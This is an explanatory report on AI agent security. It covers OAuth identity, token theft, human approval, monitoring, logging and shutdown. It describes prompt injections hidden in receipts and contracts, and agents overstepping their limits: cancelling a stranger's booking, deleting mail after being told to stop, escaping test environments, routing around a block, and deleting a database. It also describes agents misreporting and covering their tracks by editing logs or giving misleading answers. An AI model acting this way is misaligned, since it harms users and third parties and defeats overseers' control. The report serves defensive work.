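The guidance overstates what mutual TLS can do. It recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", which means that nobody can later deny having made a request. Mutual TLS proves to each side who is at the other end of a connection, but it doesn't leave a signed copy of the request to show an auditor. For that, the agent has to sign the request itself. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies do recommend signing authorised commands. Most of the identity controls are established practice for other software, which is a reasonable argument for them, but the agencies offer no measurements of how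 well any of them work for agents.

NIST began with a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to tie its identity to a person's, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. They limit the project to agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. According to Galluzzo (2026), a co-author, in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses. That is a lot of interest, though companies that sell identity products had an obvious reason to respond.

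The project has since moved towards a demonstration. FedScoop reports that in September NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) outlined an effort to identify and authorise agents that help develop and release software. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), dated 27 October, sets out ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The rules on what an agent may do should be independent of its planning, and the agent shouldn't be able to tamper with the record of its actions.

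NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. NCCoE is soliciting comments on the project on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) A firm deploying agents in December 2026 can therefore follow NIST's principles but can't yet copy a design that NIST has tested.

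### A valid token with an injected instruction

Suppose a receipt attached to one of the 40 October claims contains white text, addressed to any agent reading it, stating that the finance director has already cleared every claim from a certain salesperson. The agent accepts this as true and approves the claims. Every check passes because the token is genuine, identifies both the accountant and the agent, and covers approving the sales team's claims. The log records the approvals as authorised.

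The joint guidance describes a similar case. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log entries look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity, which delays detection.

The intersection rule still caps the loss, here at £8,000, but it can't distinguish the attacker's approvals from the accountant's. A reader commenting on NIST's August post objected more generally that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

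Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. If the model writes the explanation, injected text can influence that too. It would be safer for the accountant to authorise something specific, such as a list of claim numbers and amounts, before the agent reads any receipts, and for the authorisation server to put that list in the token. A malicious receipt could still get a bad claim on the list approved, but it couldn't add a claim or raise an amount. The NIST project also proposes tracking where prompts and data come from and using this in decisions about an agent's actions, which is similar to what CaMeL does with its labels. This would add information that a token lacks, because a token records whose authority the agent has but not whose text it has read.

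### Chains of agents

The expenses agent might pass receipts to a second agent that reads them, and that agent might call a third to convert currencies. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* argues that OAuth can support one party acting for another, but that identity, accountability and scope can fragment along a longer chain.

Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another:

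```
"act": { "sub": "reading-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" } }
```

The outer name is the agent now acting, and the inner name is the agent that passed it the work. Under RFC 8693, the receiving service may base its decision only on the current actor, and earlier actors are for information only. If the firm has stopped trusting the expenses agent, a service that follows the standard can log that agent's involvement but can't refuse the request because of it. The authorisation server has to refuse earlier, when the reading agent asks for its token.

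The delegation chain can also be lost between systems. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across several common token formats. The document proposes one, but it is an individual's draft and was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

Permissions should shrink along the chain, because each agent adds another set to the intersection. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry the original authorisation along the chain and narrow it with each delegation. But if one agent, such as the currency agent, makes its call with an old service account, the service it reaches applies that account's rights instead, and the accountant doesn't appear in its log. The joint guidance tells organisations not to let agents delegate without approval unless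 each grant has an expiry time and a recorded history.

Even a complete record may not settle who was responsible for an error. Suppose the reading agent misreads €18 as €180, the expenses agent accepts the figure and the firm pays. Each agent stayed within its permissions, and the log shows where the wrong number came from. But it doesn't show who is at fault: the reading agent's developer, whoever chose that agent to read blurry receipts, or the accountant, who could have checked the figure. The firm has to assign that responsibility in advance.

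### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift case

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, like a hotel key card. In August 2025 this led to one of the largest known thefts of data through a connected AI product. The product was Drift, a website chat assistant from the sales software company Salesloft. Many companies using Drift had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

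Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen the tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The campaign affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attackers then searched the copied data, which included customer support cases, for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

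The attackers got into Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens there, without needing to deceive a language model. Strong passwords and a second login step at the customers' end didn't stop them, because a token stands for a login that has already succeeded. Salesforce's software therefore treated the attackers' requests as permitted requests from an approved app.

Short token lifetimes alone might not have helped much. Connected apps usually also hold refresh tokens, which fetch new access tokens when the old ones expire, and a thief can take both. NIST recommends a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which makes a token useless without a matching private key. The program signs a proof for each request, stating where and when it is being sent, and the service rejects the token if the proof is missing or wrong. Someone who finds such a token in a log file can't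 use it, but an intruder on the machine that holds the key may still be able to, at least while the intrusion lasts.

Simpler limits can work too. Okta, one of the targets, said the attackers failed to get into its Salesforce account because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Narrow scopes would have reduced the damage elsewhere, since a website chat assistant rarely needs to export a company's whole history of support cases.

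On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. The draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (2025), was for government agencies and cloud providers. KPMG says that it followed several high-profile token incidents and that guidance tailored to AI agents is still to come.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants identified credential revocation as needing more attention. Disconnecting the computer an agent runs on may not end its access, because its tokens can work from any other computer. The firm needs a list of every token the agent holds and a tested way to cancel them all.

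### Existing standards or new ones

NIST wants to build on existing standards. In its August post, it argues that credential sharing, long-lived keys and overly broad access are decades-old problems, and that OAuth and SPIFFE already provide the basis for short-lived, narrow credentials. This approach is also practical, because many banks, mail services and expenses systems already accept OAuth tokens, whereas a new scheme is useless to the accountant until the services she uses adopt it.

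Critics reply that these standards depend too much on whoever administers them. A commenter from Hushmesh wrote under NIST's post that an agent inherits the trust boundary of the organisation running it, including its staff and how it manages its keys, so any other company that deals with the agent has to trust all of that too. In a public comment on the concept paper, astral100 (2026) accepts NIST's choice of standards for enterprises but asks it to add decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A DID is a name that anyone can use to look up a public key. Whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of the name without a central issuer. SpruceID also asks for portable permissions, written as signed policies that different systems can verify for themselves.

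If a supplier's agent contacts the accountant's firm using a DID, the firm can check that the agent holds the same key as last month. But the DID alone may not show that the agent belongs to the supplier, or that the supplier has authorised it to change an invoice. Anyone can create a thousand new DIDs in minutes, so someone the firm trusts still has to vouch for the agent. A DID also gives no more protection than a certificate against a stolen key or an injected instruction.

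Extending the existing standards is therefore the better choice for a firm's own agents. It is less clear whether this also holds for agents that deal with strangers, which the concept paper leaves for later. NIST says businesses may struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent, particularly if the customer has shared a password with it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is still at an early stage in its work on authenticators for agents.

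A firm can also combine decentralised identifiers (DIDs) with OAuth. The joint guidance lists DIDs alongside certificates and managed identity services as ways to give an agent an identity. An authorisation server could let a supplier's agent authenticate with a DID that the supplier has vouched for, then issue the agent an ordinary OAuth token that only allows it to submit invoices.

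## Human approval, monitoring and shutdown of agents

An agent can harm someone even when it holds a valid token and has read no hostile text. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes how Andrew, an Australian, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. The gym's software didn't enforce its own limit on advance bookings, and the agent reserved places months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the first person's place on the list, which moved Andrew up to third, and it couldn't reverse the cancellation when he asked.

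Nobody had attacked Andrew or his agent. The gym's software never checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking, so a narrower token probably wouldn't have stopped the agent from cancelling a stranger's booking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. Its notice relies on an ABC News report based on Andrew's account. Some readers doubted the story because he works for a company that sells AI products. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says that no charges have been reported and that the relevant offences require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised.

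The agency advises having a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly when those actions could affect other people. Andrew might have refused if he had seen a prompt to approve cancelling a stranger's place. That would have depended on how clear the prompt was, and perhaps on how many others he had already clicked through that day.

### How an approval step works

Suppose the accountant's agent tries to change a supplier's bank details. The model writes a request to the supplier register. Software between the agent and the register holds the request, looks up how risky that kind of action is, and runs the request, refuses it or shows it to a person. If the person says no, the register stays unchanged and the agent receives the refusal.

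The hold has to be in that software, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't enforce anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Under the joint guidance of May 2026, the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to misjudge the risk as well. Andrew's agent might well have classed the cancellation as routine.

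The agencies tell organisations to grade actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They don't provide a scale, so the grades below are one reasonable attempt for the accountant's firm.

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Can the firm undo it? | Treatment |
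|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an email to another folder | Low | Medium | Yes | Run and log |
| Draft a reply for the accountant to edit | Low | Medium | Yes, until she sends it | Run and log |
| Send a payment reminder to an existing customer | Medium | Low | No, but an apology usually settles it | Automatic check, then a ten-minute delay |
| Pay a £300 invoice to the account in the register | Medium | Low | Only if the supplier returns the money | Automatic check against the order, with a daily limit |
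| Change a supplier's bank details | High | High, because fraudsters often ask for this | Only until the next payment | Approval by someone who has phoned the supplier on a number already on file |
| Permanently delete a former supplier's records | High | Low | No | Approval, or archive the records instead |

A firm shouldn't simply average the three grades, as the last row shows. The agent will seldom delete the wrong records, but a single wrong deletion would do serious harm.

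The likelihood of harm is the hardest factor to grade because it depends on what the agent has just read. A £300 payment is riskier if the amount came from an outside email than if it came from the firm's own order. Grading each action separately also fails to account for the total amount paid, which is why payments have a daily limit.

The NCSC published its own framework in September for rating automated actions in cyber defence. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person and don't affect a system directly. The agency's David Chismon said more research was needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk, a doubt that also applies to the table above.

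### What the reviewer sees

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains to run.

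For the change of bank details, a good approval prompt would show the old and new account numbers, where the new one came from, and the date of the next payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from an action. It also warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and a page of technical detail could easily hide the line the user most needs to see.

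The approval prompt should probably leave out the agent's own justification, because the agent could talk the human reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic reviewer reads for the same reason.

### Whether people catch the dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, puts the figure at 97%. These high rates do not necessarily show that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which is better evidence of how carefully they review, though they may simply prefer a different approach.

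Anthropic also commissioned a direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

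The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a new default setting. A developer protecting her own database would presumably do better. But even if she caught dangerous commands at three times the average tester's rate, she would still miss more than half of them.

Yan tested people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. It attempted 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 113 participants used one of three designs:

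| Design | Average number of prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Approval rate when a prompt showed an overreaching action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

Almost everyone approved one of the seven actions, calling the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Without that action, the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61%.

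The third design did worst mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. Part of the gap arises because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts. That can't explain much of the result for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and 19 of those 31 approved the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who had to decide on every action individually. Yan also recruited some participants only for the third design, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, so a firm can't judge its approval step by asking staff whether they feel in control.

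Human review can work under better conditions. *Cyber roundup* (2026), a bulletin from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports that a human maintainer caught an agent's attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The maintainer knew the project and was responsible for it, unlike someone approving dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

### Fewer prompts

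The usual reply to approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model, not from a study of people, that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The basic relationship is:

share of harmful actions stopped = share sent to the reviewer × share the reviewer refuses

By Anthropic's figures, software that sends every action to a reviewer who has already seen 50 prompts would stop about 5% of harmful actions. If it sent only the riskiest tenth of actions, this tenth included 90% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer stayed as alert as the testers were early on, when they caught 17%, it would stop about 15% (0.9 × 17%). That is three times better but still poor. In Yan's study, participants who saw 10 prompts were no more careful than those who saw 18, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

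Asking for approval less often is therefore worthwhile, but it also requires better prompts and better reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several remedies: rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers with the expertise to evaluate the output, having them practise regularly without AI, and not letting people approve work they benefit from. A firm could also copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally adding a harmless fake request to the queue and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

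If a firm doesn't reduce the number of approval prompts, its staff will bypass them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. It would also be a mistake for software to learn from users' repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than a wish for the agent to decide next time.

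### Automatic checks and actions that can be undone

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. The software lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier's fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags.

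In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage reduced the share of ordinary traffic that was wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the classifier's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a set of real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The set contained only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a request to clean up some code doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

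In the later experiment, the testers blocked six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). For routine actions, a second check by a bored person seems to add very little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which fits the joint guidance's rule that agents shouldn't take high-impact actions without human approval.

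The other response is to limit the harm from mistakes. Auto mode allows edits to project files because developers can restore earlier versions. An office can do much the same by archiving records for 30 days before deleting them, holding outgoing email for ten minutes, and grouping payments into one afternoon run for a person to check. Someone who carefully reviews 20 payments together may well catch more errors than someone who answers 20 separate prompts. But the office cannot recall a confidential file after the agent has sent it, so actions that disclose data need a check beforehand.

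### What to log and where to keep it

If a firm discovers that a supplier's bank details are wrong, it needs a log of the user's original request, everything the agent read, and each tool call with its result to find out why. The log should also record which credential the agent used and on whose behalf, whether anyone had changed its permissions, who approved the change, and what the approval prompt showed. It should identify the credential without containing it, because otherwise anyone who stole the log could use the credential.

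The joint guidance asks for most of this, along with the agent's memory and internal reasoning. The reasoning may not match what the agent did, and the agencies recommend flagging discrepancies. The NCSC adds network and proxy records from the agent's sandbox, which are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's own record of events.

The agent must not be able to alter these records. An insider had the idea of deleting the firewall logs, but an agent may also tamper with records unprompted. ICAEW reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents edited earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone had raised the alarm. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that software hold deletion requests until a person has reviewed them. The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log and send it to storage under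 a separate account, where programs can add entries but not change them.

The size of these logs is a problem because an agent rereads its whole context at every step. If a task takes 100 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the final context is 50,000 tokens long. Saving the full context at every step stores 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million tokens, roughly 50 times as much as saving only the new text. Saving only the new text is easy, but the log is still long, repetitive and loosely structured, and an investigator has to find the one email that mattered. It also contains a lot of personal data, so the limits on monitoring staff apply to it too.

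### Setting alerts

Nobody reads all of this as it arrives, so software has to pick out what deserves attention. The joint guidance suggests using fixed rules and a baseline of normal behaviour that makes unusual activity stand out. Either method can trigger an alert or pause the agent.

Fixed rules suit events that should almost never happen. For example, a rule should pause an agent immediately if it tries to delete logs or change its own permissions. When the amount of activity matters, monitoring can compare it with a baseline, which would flag an agent that normally makes five payments a day but has made 30 by noon.

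Refusals should trigger a separate alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agencies likewise recommend prioritising cases in which a reviewer has refused an action or a safeguard has been triggered.

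Alerts can tire people as much as approval prompts do. If agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day, a check that wrongly flags 8.5% of them produces 850 false alarms, while one that wrongly flags 0.4% produces 40. A small security team might investigate 40 alerts a day, but it will learn to ignore them if it gets 850.

### The NCSC's interim advice and the off switch

During 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems (TechRadar, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*). After a series of such incidents, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice in detail.

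The NCSC distinguishes three levels of oversight. People "in the loop" approve an agent's actions before they happen, people "on the loop" watch and can intervene, and people "out of the loop" do not review what the agent does. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight backed by technical controls, named individuals or groups responsible for the agent's activity, and real-time monitoring. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours and letting agents run at night and on weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

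Monitoring is a weak safeguard when an agent acts faster than a person can respond. If an agent acts every two seconds and the person on duty needs five minutes to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent, it will take another 150 actions first. If those actions are payments, a limit of one every five minutes would allow only one or two in that time. The joint guidance recommends rate limits, partly to disrupt malicious workflows.

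An organisation should also always be able to shut an agent down immediately. Turner reports that this may take more than stopping the agent's program, and that the NCSC wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't plan another step. The accountant's firm would also have to revoke the agent's tokens and cancel any payments it has already scheduled. Someone should save the logs and the agent's memory before restarting it, because the memory may contain what caused the problem. The firm can rehearse these steps to see how long they take, and the joint guidance recommends testing incident response procedures.

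The NCSC described its August post as a stopgap until it finishes formal guidance with its partners. As of early December 2026, that guidance doesn't appear to have come out. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes newer NCSC advice, from 24 November, about defending against attackers' agents rather than controlling an organisation's own.

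After a shutdown, the firm still has to repair the damage. The joint guidance recommends being able to restore an agent to a version known to behave well, but restoring the agent doesn't correct the supplier register or recover a payment. People outside the firm may also need to know what happened. The UK's AI minister said in October that the government would develop ways to contain agent incidents and support those affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. In the gym case, Andrew had his agent report the flaw to the software supplier, but IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone told the other customer why they had lost their place.

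## How guidance for agents differs from guidance for chat tools

Most advice on chat tools covers what staff may type in and how far they should trust the answers. Advice on agents also has to cover permissions, credentials and the ways programs hand work to one another, because an agent can change things itself. The joint guidance of May 2026 and OWASP's list for agents both cover these topics. NIST has planned similar guidance, but its project page still showed no advice on agents in late October 2026.

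### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents differ from ordinary LLM systems because they pursue goals, work from objectives that nobody has fully specified, act autonomously and make long-term plans.

These features describe how a system works, not how much damage it can do. A simple program that emails every customer whatever a model writes has hardly any of them, but it could do a firm far more harm than a research agent that has all four and reads only public web pages.

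The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. The last column of this table is a judgement about chat tools that doesn't come from the agencies.

| Category | What can go wrong with an agent | How far it affects a chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity | Only through what the tool can read |
| Design and configuration | An outside component brings excessive permissions, or the system checks permission once at start-up and never again | Mainly through connectors |
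| Behaviour | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its user, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions | Fully, but the result is a bad answer |
| Structural | An error or a compromise spreads between connected agents and tools | Rarely |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component or decision caused a mistake | Less, because there is usually one request and one answer |

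The agencies describe an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they require a restart. A chat tool with the same flaw could only recommend disabling them, and an administrator would probably refuse.

Their procurement scenario shows how the risks combine. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can therefore change contracts and approve payments while the log looks legitimate.

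If the organisation had used a chat tool, the same compromised component could have given a buyer false information about a supplier. But the buyer would have had to change the contract themselves, and might have noticed something odd.

The agencies use this scenario to illustrate privilege risks, but it also fits other categories. The single permission review is a design fault, the other agents' trust is a structural fault, and the misleading log is an accountability problem. If a firm assigned each category to a different team, every team might think another was responsible.

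The scenario is invented, and the agencies give no count of real incidents. They say threat intelligence on agents is still developing and that existing frameworks concentrate on weaknesses in LLMs. They cite OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications as an example, although OWASP had published a separate list for agents five months earlier, which the agencies include in their further reading.

Prompt injection is less prominent in this guidance than in advice on chat tools. The agencies treat it as one weakness that agents inherit from LLMs, and give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They do not call injection the most persistent and difficult-to-fix threat anywhere in the document, though some summaries say they do.

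### OWASP's two lists

OWASP has separate lists for LLMs and agents. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that uses tools and memory to act and affects other systems. More than 100 people contributed to the agent list, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names an incident for six of the ten entries.

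The table pairs each agent risk with its closest match on the 2026 LLM list. The pairings are approximate because several agent risks relate to more than one LLM risk.

| Agent list | Closest LLM entry | What is different for an agent | Named incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection | The attacker redirects a whole plan, not one answer | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
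| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency | Credentials pass between tasks or agents | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Outside tools and agents load while the system runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling | The agent writes code and runs it | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | The attacker plants false information in what the agent remembers | Gemini memory attack |
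| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | None | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | None | One error sets off others in connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | None | The agent departs from its purpose while appearing legitimate | Replit |

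Seven of the entries on OWASP's list for agents extend a known LLM risk, and three are new. The evidence for the new ones is thin. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recounts a real incident, the Replit case, in which an AI coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. For cascading failures he gives only a general example, in which a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack and the defence agents that trust it shut down parts of the network. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the list are not theoretical, but that claim is easier to accept for code execution than for forged messages between agents. OWASP compiled the list before it began weighing incident records for its LLM ranking, so the order of the entries appears to rest on expert judgement.

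Three entries on the LLM list have no close equivalent on the agent list but still apply to agents: sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and hidden context exposure. In unbounded consumption, someone makes a system do expensive work at little cost to themselves, and an agent that can run for hours increases the bill. Invicti reports that OWASP now recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. Hidden context includes system prompts and tool descriptions. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume outsiders can discover this material and to keep passwords and tokens out of it. A team that used only the agent list could miss this advice.

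Anyone combining OWASP's LLM and agent lists has to check which edition of the LLM list is cited. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a cross-reference from the older agent list can lead to the wrong risk. The table comparing OWASP's lists in *Framework Mapping and Comparison* uses the 2025 LLM edition.

The two lists have moved closer together. The 2026 LLM list ranks excessive agency higher than before, and Invicti quotes its main advice as "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Developers should instead make sure nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model, which is in effect advice for systems that can act. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project took over the Agent Control Standard, which it hopes will extend its guidance to enforcing rules while an agent runs.

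### NIST's profile and its unfinished overlays

NIST's main document on generative AI is the profile it published in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. It covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. One of these risks is information security, which includes prompt injection. Most of the others concern harmful, false or unlawful content, such as invented facts, biased output and help with making weapons.

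Two of the profile's risks correspond roughly to entries on OWASP's agent list. "Human-AI configuration" includes people relying too heavily on a system, which resembles OWASP's entry on human-agent trust exploitation. "Value chain and component integration" covers parts from outside suppliers, as does OWASP's agentic supply chain entry. Nothing in the profile matches forged messages between agents.

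NIST plans to cover agents in a set of control overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The planned use cases are generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's example of an agent is an office copilot that creates calendar entries.

The agent overlay doesn't appear to exist yet, even as a public draft. NIST (2026) planned to release it last and aimed to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI volume by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June. On 20 October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The main news on the page was that the project had been renamed to use the new federal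 term for AI. NIST plans to finish every volume in 2027 if it has the resources.

The outline does show what an overlay will contain. For each control, NIST will state whether the control is already in its standard set for moderate-impact systems, which stage of the AI system's life it applies to, and how to adapt it. The draft entry on least privilege, for instance, extends the rule from users to services, models and pipelines. NIST assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and the standard controls in place, so a small firm couldn't start with an overlay.

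NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) predicted that the controls for AI would largely resemble those for any software. The six agencies agree, and advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks. The overlays should be easier to audit against than the agencies' guidance because each recommendation will have a control number. Until they come out, NIST offers firms little advice on agents beyond the identity project described earlier.

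The British code that ETSI's standard is based on has a similar gap. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the code's implementation guide, said in January 2026 that an addendum on agents was in progress.

### A contracts assistant that learns to send

Suppose the accountant's firm gives its in-house lawyers an assistant that answers questions about contracts, and later lets it amend contracts and send them to suppliers. This changes almost everything about the risk, even though the model and the documents are the same.

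| | Answers questions about contracts | Amends and sends contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Asset at risk | Confidential terms and the quality of the lawyers' advice | The same, plus the contracts and the firm's legal commitments |
| Effect of an injection | A wrong answer, or leaked terms if the answer can load outside content | A changed clause in a document that reaches another company |
| Whose permissions apply | The lawyer's right to read, if the search respects it | Whatever the lawyer, the agent and the task all allow |
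| Point of human review | When the lawyer reads the answer | Before the agent sends the document |
| What the firm logs | The question, the documents retrieved and the answer | The same, plus each edit, tool call, credential, approval and recipient |
| How the firm undoes harm | It corrects the answer and tells anyone who relied on it | It restores the old version and may need the supplier's consent to correct a signed one |

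Suppose a supplier's draft contract contains hidden text claiming that the firm's standard terms limit the supplier's liability to £50,000, when the real figure is £500,000. A lawyer who asks a chat tool whether the draft matches the standard terms may wrongly be told that it does, but she can still open the terms and see the mistake. If she tells an agent to bring the draft into line and return it to the supplier, the agent may insert the lower figure and send it before she can check. Once both sides have signed, the firm has to persuade the supplier to accept the higher limit or go to court.

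In the first version, a human check takes no extra work, because the lawyer asked the question in order to read the answer. In the second, reading the document before it goes out is an extra task, and the firm gave her an agent partly to save her from such tasks. As the section on human approval showed, people easily click through steps like that.

Longer jobs also leave more room for ordinary mistakes. An assistant that answers a single question correctly 98% of the time would complete a job that needs 20 correct steps in a row only about 67% of the time (0.98^20), assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. Real agents often correct themselves, but an uncorrected error in an early step can spoil everything after it.

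In at least one row, the agent is no worse than the chat tool: if either version leaks confidential terms, the firm can't get them back. The firm therefore has good reason to keep the chat tool's basic protections when it adds new powers. These include blocking images from outside sites and limiting search to what each lawyer has the right to access.

The firm could also let the assistant amend contracts but not send them. The assistant would save its edits as tracked changes in a new version, and a lawyer would send the document. This would remove a lot of risk, because most of the irreversible harm comes from sending. The firm would lose little of the time saved, since most of that probably comes from drafting.

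### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

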